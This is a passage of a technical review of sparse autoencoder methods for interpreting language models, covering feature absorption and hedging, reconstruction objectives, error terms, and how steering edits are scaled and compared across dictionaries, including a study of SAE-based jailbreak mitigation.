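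The method is better at ruling out L0 values that are too low than at finding an exact optimum. In layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, c_dec was nearly flat over a wide range, and its minimum was at a higher L0 than the one with the best probing results. A version of the method that adjusts L0 during training needed a lot of tuning on real models.

A single L0 may not suit every latent, either. At L0 = 750, some latents in a BatchTopK SAE seemed to become purer while others became more mixed. BatchTopK's shared threshold can be too strict for some latents and too loose for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did much better on probing at high L0. The best L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. When an SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 artificial features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6.

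### Absorption: a general latent with exceptions

Some features always occur together with a more general one. For example, every "short" token starts with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) show that an SAE can use one fewer active latent in such cases by building the general feature into the specific feature's latent. They call this absorption.

Their main example comes from an SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, trained on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. It is active on most such words but not on "short", where latent 1085 is active instead. The researchers trained a probe to find the model's "starts with S" direction. Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But its activation on "short" is about five times latent 6510's usual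 activation, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

The researchers then asked the model for the word's first letter and ablated each latent in turn. Ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for S over other letters. After they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, ablating that latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was using the "starts with S" information, but in this dictionary it came from the "short" latent. Ablating latent 6510 on this token changes nothing because its strength is already zero, so someone who ran only that ablation could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the word's first letter.

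A short calculation shows why training favors absorption. Let p be the general feature ("starts with S") and s the specific one ("short"), both with strength 1:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | p and s | p and 0.71p + 0.71s |
| Strengths on "sand" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Strengths on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Sum of strengths on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |
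| Active latents on "short" | 2 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly, apart from anything else specific to "sand". Absorption lowers both the L1 penalty and the number of active latents, so switching from one sparsity pressure to the other doesn't remove the incentive for absorption. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE on artificial data and in TopK SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption also matches the zero-error solution in the two-feature example above, where f₂ never occurs without f₁.

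The general latent may still activate weakly when the specific feature is present. In another artificial experiment, the strength of the general feature varied slightly. When the specific feature was also present, the general latent had strength 0.22 if the general feature had strength 1, and 0 if it had strength 0.75. Ablating the general latent at strength 0.22 would remove only a small part of the general feature.

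To measure how often absorption happens, the researchers looked for words whose first letter the probe identified correctly but for which none of the SAE's main latents for that letter activated. They counted a case only if one other latent pointed partly along the probe's direction and had a much larger ablation effect than any other. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe got right. In the 2024 measurements on Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, the rate was higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. The measure probably understates the problem, since it misses cases where several latents share the general feature or where the main latent is weakly active. It also covers only one spelling task, and only the model's first 18 layers because in later layers the information has already moved to another token.

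The same experiments complicate the advice to use an L0 near 200. The clearest first-letter latents occurred at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. At lower L0, the latents missed more of the words they should have detected. At higher L0, they were active on more words that start with other letters. The best value also varied between letters, so an L0 that works well on average may not be best for a particular feature.

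Sparsity can also remove the specific latents and keep the general one. *HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for this case, in which a dictionary represents apples, bananas and pears with a shared fruit direction. Suppose k specific features are active, each with a part of size α that the shared direction doesn't cover, and each active latent costs λ. Using only the shared latent costs λ + kα², while using k specific latents costs kλ. The shared latent becomes cheaper when

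λ > α²k ÷ (k − 1)

which is the boundary that *HiPACE* gives. With three active features and α = 0.5, it lies at 0.375. Above this value, a researcher looking for a "banana" latent to steer may find only "fruit", even if the model represents bananas separately.

### Hedging: too few latents

Absorption requires the general feature and the specific feature to each have a latent. In a smaller dictionary, the specific feature may have none. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an existing latent then picks up part of the missing feature. They call this hedging.

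They demonstrated this with a single latent and two features, f₁ and f₂, where f₂ occurs only with f₁. Suppose f₁ occurs alone on 30% of tokens and both occur on 10%. A latent along f₁ has an average squared error of 0.1, since it misses f₂ whenever f₂ is present. The error is lowest, at about 0.07, for a latent along 0.96f₁ + 0.29f₂. Steering ten units along this latent adds almost three units of f₂.

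The researchers attribute hedging to the reconstruction loss, which favors representing two features imperfectly over representing one perfectly. The sparsity penalty is not responsible, since the minimum of the loss stayed in the same place when they changed the L1 coefficient from 0 to 0.1. Including f₂ doesn't change which tokens the latent is active on and barely changes its average strength. Lowering the sparsity penalty would therefore not fix a mixed latent.

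When two features tend to occur together but can each occur alone, a stronger penalty can reduce hedging. A latent that includes some of f₂ is also active on tokens with f₂ alone, which raises the L1 penalty. In the experiment, hedging occurred with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 and disappeared with 0.1. The stronger penalty did not help when the features tended to avoid each other, because the latent included a negative amount of f₂, which doesn't make it active more often. With a second latent, the SAE recovered both features in both cases, even with the weak penalty.

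When the two features were independent, the latent learned f₁ correctly, but the decoder offset contained 0.2 units of f₂, which was present on 20% of tokens. This supports the explanation above for why uncorrelated features did not mix at low L0.

One test for hedging in language models adds 64 latents to a trained SAE and continues training. If an old latent had included part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should move away from the new one. The test measures how far the old directions move within the space of the new latents, minus the movement expected for random directions. On Gemma-2-2b, with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents or fewer, but even the largest dictionary had some. Changing L0 between about 5 and 200 mattered much less than changing dictionary size. BatchTopK SAEs seemed to hedge more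 than L1 SAEs, perhaps because an L1 penalty discourages mixtures of positively correlated features.

A larger dictionary therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs have the same trade-off within one dictionary. Their latents are arranged in nested groups, and each group is trained to reconstruct the activation by itself. This discourages exceptions in the general latents, because the smallest group can't use specific latents outside it. But the smallest group is in effect a small dictionary, so it hedges. Chanin and colleagues reduced the weight of the smaller groups in the loss. In an artificial example with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 for the smallest group made hedging and absorption nearly cancel. When the specific features had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them.

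### Distortion without a penalty on strength

Limits and penalties can both distort directions, but applying less pressure can allow other distortions. TopK has no penalty on strength, which prevents shrinkage. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that in models where one direction accounts for most of the variance, the lack of a penalty also lets TopK spread that direction over many latents whose perpendicular parts cancel. Each of the ten models in the study had between 38 and 106 such latents, about 1% of those in use. In three of the models, latents that point at least slightly along the dominant direction took up about 63 of the 64 available places on tokens with extreme activation values.

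Removing a single one of these latents raised GPT-2's perplexity by as much as 17%. The researchers took the 50 latents with the largest effects and removed only the part of each contribution perpendicular to the dominant direction, which left the reconstruction of that direction intact. In four models, this alone produced 88 to 100% of the average damage from removing the latents entirely. The damage thus seems to come mainly from breaking the cancellation between latents. Much of the ablation effect reflects how the SAE divided up the activation, so a large effect is weaker evidence than usual that the model relies on the feature.

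An L1 penalty discourages this arrangement, and adding one to TopK on GPT-2 made the most important latents far more consistent between training runs. Gated SAEs allow a more specific test because their usual penalty acts on the gate and not on activation size. Adding a penalty on activation size raised the share of important latents that recurred in another run from 11% to 98%. At a lower penalty setting, the share was 89% when the penalty acted only on the parameters that set the size, and 10% when it acted only through the shared encoder.

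Adding the L1 penalty reduced the partly aligned latents' share of the 50 most important latents in GPT-2 from 94% to 73%, but their total number rose from 65 to 1,307. Most of them now recurred between runs. The penalty therefore made the solution more repeatable without reducing the dominant direction to a single latent.

A different remedy avoids the penalty and the shrinkage it can cause. The researchers removed the dominant direction from the activations, trained a TopK SAE on the rest, and added the direction back after reconstruction. In the affected models, at least 73% of the most important latents then appeared again in another run. Reconstruction of everything outside the dominant direction also improved in every model tested, by 0.8% to 33.9%.

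For an existing SAE, a researcher can instead leave the partly aligned latents out of the importance ranking. To test whether this helps interventions, the study selected five of the top 50 latents and used them to try to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". An edit counted as successful only if the preference changed with the subject and not with another noun in the sentence. With the original ranking, the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Excluding the partly aligned latents raised it to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, where the dominant direction is weaker, the success rate was 64 to 65% with either ranking.

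## Choosing the reconstruction objective: what happens when errors enter the model

The squared reconstruction error, along with the pressure toward sparsity, shapes an SAE by determining what it leaves out when it can't represent everything. It depends only on the length of the error e, so it weights all directions equally, but the rest of the model responds strongly to changes in some directions and hardly at all to changes in others.

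### Equal errors, unequal effects

For example, a model might be choosing between "is" and "are", with a probability of 50% for each. Moving the activation one unit along a direction u raises the log-odds of "is" by 2, and moving it one unit along a perpendicular direction v raises them by 0.2. One reconstruction of the activation is one unit short along u, and another is one unit short along v.

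| Missing part | Squared error | Probability of "is" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of u | 1 | 12% | 0.43 |
| 1 unit of v | 1 | 45% | 0.005 |

The KL divergence in the last column measures how far the output probabilities have moved:

KL = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is a token's probability in the original model and q is its probability after the replacement. A tenfold difference in sensitivity produces an almost 90-fold difference in KL divergence.

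The objective also affects which features get a latent. Suppose the activation contains 1 unit of u and 2 units of v, and the SAE has room for only one of them. Representing v leaves a squared error of 1, while representing u leaves 4, so training on squared error favors v. But omitting u puts the log-odds off by 2, while omitting v puts them off by only 0.4. The resulting dictionary therefore has no latent for u, even though u matters more to the output.

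### Gurnee's test and its replies

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors disturb a model more than their size would suggest. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with SAE reconstructions and, for comparison, with random points equally far from the original activations. In the residual stream, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

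Shrinkage makes reconstructions too short, but this loss of length does not explain the gap. Giving the original activation the length of its reconstruction had almost no effect on the output, and restoring the reconstruction to full length slightly increased the KL divergence. Shrinkage could still contribute by changing the reconstruction's direction. For example, an L1 penalty that lowers latent strengths from 4 and 1 to 3.5 and 0.5 turns the reconstruction toward the stronger latent, and rescaling the whole vector can't undo that.

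The replies concerned Gurnee's random errors, which were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If activations varied along only 10 of 100 dimensions and the model ignored the other 90, about 90% of a random error's squared length would lie in the ignored dimensions. An SAE's error would probably lie mostly in the 10 that the model uses.

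In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) found evidence for this, although they did not test SAE errors. Uniformly random directions changed GPT-2's output much less than directions based on random activations with a realistic mean and covariance. They also found plateaus around real activations, where small random changes barely affect the output. However, their directions ran from the original activation toward another one, so moving along them also removed part of the original.

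Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, corrected this and repeated Gurnee's test. They drew two artificial activations from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones, and used the difference between them as the direction of the random error. The mean cancels but the covariance structure remains, so the error lies mostly in directions along which activations normally vary. This baseline does not preserve clusters of activations or any connection to the current token. Differences between two real activations had nearly the same effect as differences between artificial ones, which suggests the lost structure matters little for this comparison.

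Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the original gap with uniformly random errors. With their own baseline, the gap nearly disappeared in layer 6. In other layers, the KL divergences were generally closer than before, but the results varied considerably. Much of Gurnee's gap therefore arose because uniformly random errors are mild. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction still changes the output just as much, but at least in layer 6, the damage is about what one would expect from an ordinary variation of the same size.

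### The predictable part of the error

If SAE errors were random noise, their effects might average out over many prompts. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of the error is systematic. They used linear regression to predict the error from the original activation, which splits it into two parts:

e = Bx + r

The matrix B is the best linear predictor of the error (apart from a constant), and r is the remaining nonlinear error. For example, if an SAE has no latent for a feature along u, it always misses (u · x)u, which is linear in x. If a latent switches off only when its feature is weak, the error is nonlinear in x.

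The experiments used JumpReLU and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. A regression predicting the error vector explained between 15% and 72% of its variance, with lower values for larger dictionaries and higher L0. A separate regression predicting the squared length of the error usually explained 70 to 95% of the variance. Large SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as small ones.

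The predictable part of the error is more than leftover shrinkage. The reconstructions were about 10% too short. If the regression had captured only that shrinkage, its predictions would have pointed almost exactly along x, but their cosine similarity with x was only about 0.5.

A larger dictionary seems to reduce mainly the linear part of the error. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0, though it fell somewhat in other layers. A better search for the active latents and their strengths lowered the total FVU by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part had a higher FVU (0.59) than one trained on the linear part (0.54), and its latents were less interpretable. The researchers conclude that the nonlinear part probably contains fewer features that a larger SAE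 could still learn.

Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the predictions recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size. Researchers therefore can't dismiss the nonlinear error as noise that has no effect on the model, or assume that the linear error is harmless because it is predictable.

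### Training on the model's output

The direct way to make an SAE preserve what matters to the output is to include the output in the training loss. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, insert the reconstruction into the model, run the remaining layers and compare the output probabilities with the original ones. The model's own weights stay fixed. They compared three losses:

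standard: ‖x − x̂‖² + L1 penalty

end-to-end: KL + L1 penalty

end-to-end with downstream term: KL + L1 penalty + squared errors at later layers

The table describes three SAEs from layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that worsen the model's predictions by a similar amount. The last column shows the increase in next-token loss, where the loss is the average of −ln(probability of the actual next token).

| Training loss | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in next-token loss |
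|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with downstream term | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At equal L0, both end-to-end SAEs increased loss by less than 45% as much as the standard SAE did, but they took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train. Giving the standard SAE more data or a larger dictionary did not noticeably narrow the gap in loss.

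A reconstruction can match the model's output without using the same directions as the original activation. Suppose orthogonal unit directions a and b each raise the log-odds of a word by 1 per unit, and the activation is 3a. A reconstruction of 3b gives the same output, so the KL divergence is zero, even though the squared error is 18. If a researcher then ablates the latent along b, the log-odds fall by 3, whether or not the error term is included. This drop looks like strong evidence that the model uses b on this input, even though b was absent from the original activation.

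Braun and colleagues found signs of this problem. Inserting an end-to-end SAE's reconstruction into the model moved activations in later layers much further from the original ones than inserting a standard SAE's did. End-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different latents, which suggests that many dictionaries can produce the same output. Adding the downstream term brought the errors in later layers close to those of the standard SAE and made the latents similar across training runs.

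Lee and Heimersheim also tested what happens away from the exact reconstruction. They moved from the original activation toward the reconstruction and then past it. With end-to-end SAEs, the KL divergence stayed low at first but rose sharply beyond a distance of about 50, compared with an average distance of 82 between two real activations. They also added the directions of inactive latents to activations. At a similar L0, latents from the purely end-to-end SAE changed the output least. In a longer forum version of the paper, they suggest that end-to-end training lowers KL divergence by using directions outside the normal range of activations, though they did not test this directly. Whatever the cause, steering and ablation also move the activation away from the point where training matched the output.

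Later work uses KL divergence only at the end of training. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, first trains an SAE on squared error and then fine-tunes it on 25 million tokens with

loss = ½(‖x − x̂‖² + α × KL)

The factor α multiplies the KL divergence and is set for each batch to the squared error divided by the KL divergence, so the two terms have the same size. Fine-tuning on this combined loss removed 20 to 50% of the increase in next-token loss. It usually matched or beat full end-to-end training, but did worse on Gemma-2-2B with only 20 active latents per token. Fine-tuning on KL divergence alone gave about the same next-token loss but a much larger squared error, so the squared-error term constrains how the model reaches its output with little harm to the output itself.

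Much of the original error seems to have a simple cause. A rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of the improvement, and combining several correction methods added little. This would fit the finding by Engels and colleagues that a large part of the error is linear, although neither study tested whether the two are the same.

Lower KL divergence did not consistently improve interventions. Karvonen used SAEBench, whose tests include ablating latents to remove a misleading cue from a classifier, and changing one fact about a city without changing others. Fine-tuning improved ReLU SAEs on the city test but made them worse at removing the cue. TopK SAEs showed the reverse pattern, with smaller and less consistent changes. SAEs trained fully end-to-end scored notably lower on several of these tests than SAEs that were trained the standard way and then fine-tuned, despite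 a similar next-token loss. Karvonen notes that the tests may favor latents that are easy to separate over those that are faithful to the model, so a lower score doesn't prove that an SAE is less accurate.

### Scores for current SAEs

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in *Gemma Scope 2*. They trained them on squared error and fine-tuned only a few with KL divergence, using Karvonen's loss with an adjustable balance between the two terms. FVU was similar for SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs, but the residual-stream SAEs consistently increased next-token loss more. This may be because replacing the residual stream affects the combined output of all earlier layers, while replacing an MLP output affects only one addition to the stream. Comparing transcoders by FVU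 can also mislead, because the one with the lower FVU sometimes has the higher KL divergence.

Many evaluations report a rescaled KL divergence. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the SAEBench definition:

KL score = 1 − (KL with the reconstruction ÷ KL with the activation set to zero)

A score of 1 is perfect, but setting the whole residual stream to zero does so much damage that even a noticeable error scores close to 1. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, the listing for a public SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, gives a KL divergence of 0.10 with the reconstruction and 10.06 with zeros, so the score is 0.99. The reconstruction raises next-token loss from 2.94 to 3.05, which also scores 0.99 but means about 12% higher perplexity. If a researcher's edit to a single latent has a KL divergence of 0.01, inserting the reconstruction disturbs the output ten times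 as much as the edit.

Another weakness of next-token loss is that it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) report reconstructions that give a lower loss than the original model. For each token, their method selects the layer whose activation contributes most to predicting the next token, and replaces only that activation. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 64 active latents, this lowered the loss by 0.20, while an ordinary TopK SAE raised it by 0.10.

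Zeng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the SAE removing parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction. However, the method uses the true next token to choose the layer where the reconstruction is inserted. The reconstruction depends only on earlier text, but this choice could still give the model an advantage it wouldn't normally have. Whatever the cause, an SAE that improves the model's predictions has changed them, which KL divergence from the original output would measure as error. The lower loss is therefore not evidence of a more faithful reconstruction.

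An SAE can get a good reconstruction score even when its latents don't match the model's features. On artificial data with known features, the SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features.

### Keeping or dropping the error term

No current objective eliminates reconstruction error, so a researcher who edits a latent must decide what to do with the rest of the activation. Four runs of the model separate the possible effects. In this invented example, Δ is the vector that an ablation adds, and the output is the log-odds of the correct answer.

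| Activation passed on | Error term | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| x | kept | 4.0 |
| x + Δ | kept | 3.0 |
| x̂ | dropped | 2.5 |
| x̂ + Δ | dropped | 0.5 |

The ablation lowers the log-odds by 1 with the error kept and by 2 with it dropped. The drop of 3.5 from the first row to the last is the sum of this 2 and the 1.5 from dropping the error.

To test a claim about a single latent, such as whether removing it changes the answer, it is usually better to keep the reconstruction error, because starting from x̂ may change the model's response to the edit. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that artificial activations built from SAE latents lack the plateaus around real activations, even when they match some statistical properties of real latents. If reconstructions behave similarly, the same edit could have a larger effect at x̂ than at x.

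Keeping the error is hardest to justify when a researcher claims that a set of latents explains a behavior. The error passes everything the dictionary missed to the later layers, so the model can still give the right answer even if the chosen latents contribute little. Karvonen points out that the circuits of Marks and colleagues treat the error as a separate component, and that this component is often among the largest contributors to the output. To test whether the latents are sufficient, a researcher has to drop the error and measure how much of the behavior remains.

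A stored error can also cause a problem when the edit happens in an earlier layer. Suppose a researcher removes a feature in layer 5 and, in layer 10, adds back the error from the unedited run. Since a large part of that error is a linear function of the original layer-10 activation, adding it back may reintroduce some of the information the edit removed. Recomputing the error after the edit avoids this, but the error can then carry part of the edit's effect that no latent represents.

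A small error term doesn't guarantee a small error after ablation, either. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows this for two latents that reconstruct an activation together and whose components perpendicular to it cancel. The closer the latents are to perpendicular to the activation, the stronger both must be to reconstruct it, so the error after removing one can be arbitrarily large.

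In the example with four runs, a researcher can report that the ablation lowers the log-odds by 1 in the model as it normally runs. The drop from 4.0 to 2.5 when the error is removed is a separate result, which means that the answer also depends on information the dictionary doesn't capture. Naming more of the active latents won't identify that information.

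## Steering: setting the strength and comparing dictionaries

Researchers usually choose the size of a steering edit as a multiple of the latent's recorded strength, so errors in that strength change the size of the edit. A multiplier that works well in one dictionary can be far too large or too small in another, even if both dictionaries contain the same direction.

### From a latent to a steering score

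Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, use a common version of the procedure, which they adapted from a 2025 benchmark called AxBench. They start with a latent and a short description of it, which a language model writes after reading texts where the latent is active. They then steer with

x′ = x + αmd

Here d is the unit-length decoder direction, m is a recorded strength such as the latent's maximum, and α is the multiplier. For each latent, they try six multipliers while the model responds to ten instructions.

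Another language model acts as a judge and rates each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept (C), whether it addresses the instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 ÷ (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. The researchers pick the multiplier with the best average score on five of the instructions and report the latent's score on the other five.

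Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model with an "alcohol" latent and asked it how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered correctly, then warned about excessive drinking. This answer got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. When they used a "China" latent and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. That answer also got 2 for the concept, but its overall score was 0 because it ignored the instruction.

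The way researchers fit the SAE affects each step:

| Step | Influence of the fit |
|---|---|
| Choosing a latent | The fit determines which concepts have a latent and whether its direction mixes several features. |
| Describing it | The description depends on where the latent is active, and so on the threshold or limit. |
| Setting the scale m | The maximum strength depends on shrinkage and on how the dictionary divides a feature among latents. |
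| Choosing α | The best multiplier depends on m. |
| Scoring | The judge looks for the described concept, so a poor description lowers the score even if the edit has a clear effect. |

### Why equal multipliers are not equal edits

Suppose two dictionaries contain the same direction for a concept, but the latent's maximum strength is 50 in dictionary A and 30 in dictionary B. Adding 30 units along that direction is too little for the concept to appear. Adding 50 or 60 units produces a brief mention in a good answer (C = 1, I = 2, F = 2). At around 90 to 100 units, the concept is prominent but the answer gets worse (C = 2, I = 1, F = 1), and at 150 units the model ignores the instruction.

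| Multiplier α | Units added, A | Score, A | Units added, B | Score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.5 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.2 | 60 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 150 | 0 | 90 | 1.2 |

Dictionary A looks better at a multiplier of 1, and dictionary B at 2 or 3. The model and the direction are the same throughout, so these differences don't reflect the quality of the dictionaries.

Shrinkage from an L1 penalty is only one possible cause of such a gap. If a dictionary splits a feature between two latents, the recorded strength of each is lower. In a TopK dictionary, the recorded strengths can be much larger than the amount of the feature present if several latents have components perpendicular to the feature's direction that cancel. The maximum also depends on the sample of text, since a single unusual token can set it and adding text can raise it but not lower it.

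Choosing the multiplier separately for each latent removes much of the problem. In the example, both dictionaries would then reach 1.5. But researchers test only a few values, and if they had tried only 2 and 3, dictionary A's best score would have been 1.2. The problem is worse when researchers use one value for every latent, as AxBench did, according to Jørgensen and Hansen.

### Matching edits by size or by side effect

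The simplest way to compare the dictionaries fairly is to make both edits the same length. When the decoder direction has length 1, the edit has length αm, so a multiplier of 1.2 in dictionary A matches a multiplier of 2 in dictionary B because both add 60 units. Any remaining difference in the output comes from the directions.

Clamping adds a smaller vector on tokens where the latent is already active, so a researcher who clamps can match the average length of the added vector over the tokens that the edit changes.

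The length of an edit to several latents has to be measured on the vector sum of their contributions. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding fixed amounts to any number of latents, while keeping the error term, is the same as adding one fixed vector to the activation. Three units each of two latents give a vector of length 6 if their directions coincide, but about 4.2 if they are perpendicular. Matching edits by the sum of their strengths would treat these two as equal.

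Equal length is a reasonable standard for comparing edits within one layer of one model. It is less informative across layers, where typical activation lengths can be very different. The model is also more sensitive to some directions than others, so two edits of the same length can do very different amounts of damage.

The alternative is to compare methods under the same limit on side effects. Assogba and colleagues do this in a study of defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They measure changes in knowledge, instruction-following and fluency, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For a chosen limit v, they keep the setting with the highest safety score among those where no measure falls by more than v.

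The SAE method finds latents whose strength on a harmful request changes when a jailbreak prompt surrounds it, then shifts those latents back toward their values without the jailbreak. The main baseline applies the same kind of average shift, computed directly from the activations without an SAE. The table gives safety scores out of 100.

| Model | Unsteered | SAE, v = 0.1 | No SAE, v = 0.1 | SAE, no limit | No SAE, no limit |
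|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 98.9 | 99.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 99.3 | 97.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 99.2 | 97.5 |

With a limit on side effects, the SAE method is clearly ahead on Llama and Qwen, slightly ahead on the smaller Gemma model and about level on the larger one. Without the limit, both methods score nearly perfectly and almost equally, but fluency is below 21 out of 100 in every case, and models that can barely write a sentence rarely give harmful answers.

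Some of that advantage may come from how the settings were searched. The SAE method has two adjustable settings, the number of latents and the multiplier, while the method without an SAE has only one, so the search had more chances to find a good SAE result just inside the limit. On Llama, results for the method without an SAE jumped abruptly between settings, and its best permitted setting had almost no effect on safety. A finer search might have found a better one.

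Matching by length helps show whether one dictionary has a more effective direction, while matching by side effects shows which dictionary gives more control for the same damage. Using a single multiplier across dictionaries doesn't reliably show either, so a comparison should use at least one kind of matching and preferably report results at several levels.

### Ninety dictionaries compared

To test how dictionary design relates to steering, Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs at six values of L0 on each of three models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B). Each SAE had 16,384 latents and reconstructed the residual stream at one middle layer. For each SAE, they compared the average steering score of 100 latents with an interpretability score, which reflects how well a language model can predict from a latent's description where it will be active.

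They measured agreement between interpretability and steering scores with Kendall's τ, which compares how the two scores order each pair of SAEs. Without ties, τ is the share of pairs ordered the same way minus the share ordered in opposite ways. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association.

Over all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs. The association varied with L0:

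| Approximate L0 | τ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.63 |
| 160 | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 |
| 320 | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.52 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 |
| 820 | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 |

Interpretability is therefore a useful guide among the sparsest dictionaries, but there is no sign that it helps at an L0 of 520 or more. The intervals are wide because each row has only 15 SAEs. These come from three models, so differences between models could also affect τ. For every design except Gated SAEs, τ was between 0.32 and 0.42. For Gated SAEs it was −0.20, with an interval that includes zero.

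The table doesn't show which L0 gives the best steering. The two rankings could agree among SAEs with an L0 of 50 even if all of those SAEs steered badly.

The interpretability score may be part of why agreement falls, because the task it measures changes with L0. For each latent, a language model is used to classify which of 14 passages activate it, and ten of these are random passages of 21 tokens. With 16,384 latents, the average latent is active on about 0.3% of tokens at an L0 of 50 and on 5% at an L0 of 820. If activations occurred independently on each token, about 6% of random passages would contain one at the lower L0 and 66% at the higher. Answering "inactive" for every random passage would then usually be right at the lower L0 and usually wrong at the higher.

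The concepts also differ between dictionaries, because each SAE has its own 100 latents and descriptions. One description is "various forms of the word 'energy'", which a model can easily work into an answer. Another is "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts", which gives the judge little to look for. An SAE can score higher because its latents have simpler descriptions, even if its directions are no better. Steering every dictionary toward the same concepts would remove this difference, but would require finding a suitable latent for each concept in each dictionary.

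### Selecting latents by their effect on the output

A latent can reliably detect a concept even if steering along its direction barely changes what the model writes. Average steering scores in the study were only 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2 before any latents were selected. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of finding latents with a larger effect on the output.

The first is the output score, which Arad, Mueller and Belinkov proposed in 2025. It measures how much amplifying a latent raises the probability and rank of the tokens that the latent's direction promotes most directly.

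Wang and colleagues' own measure uses only the model's confidence in its most likely next token:

C = −ln(probability of the most likely token)

They record how much C changes when they amplify a latent on the phrase "From my experience,". For example, if the highest probability falls from 50% to 25%, C rises by 0.69. They consider latents that cause large changes in either direction, whatever their descriptions.

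The fitted strengths can also affect this selection. Wang and colleagues describe the amplification as multiplying the latent's strength by ten. On that description, doubling the strength a dictionary records for the same direction doubles the size of the edit, and a latent that is inactive on the test phrase is not edited. Adding a vector of fixed length along each direction would avoid both problems.

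Selecting by the output score raised the average steering score to 0.23–0.29, depending on the model. Selecting by the change in confidence raised it to 0.29–0.40. The next table averages the published scores for each design over the three models.

| Design | No selection | Output score | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.169 | 0.256 | 0.309 |
| BatchTopK | 0.163 | 0.289 | 0.444 |
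| ReLU with L1 | 0.155 | 0.233 | 0.346 |
| JumpReLU | 0.133 | 0.244 | 0.315 |
| Gated | 0.124 | 0.278 | 0.280 |

The designs' ranking depends on how the researcher selects latents. TopK ranks first without selection but fourth with selection by confidence. Gated SAEs rank last without selection but second with selection by output score, mainly because of a high result on Gemma-2-9B. A claim that one design steers better than another therefore must state the selection rule.

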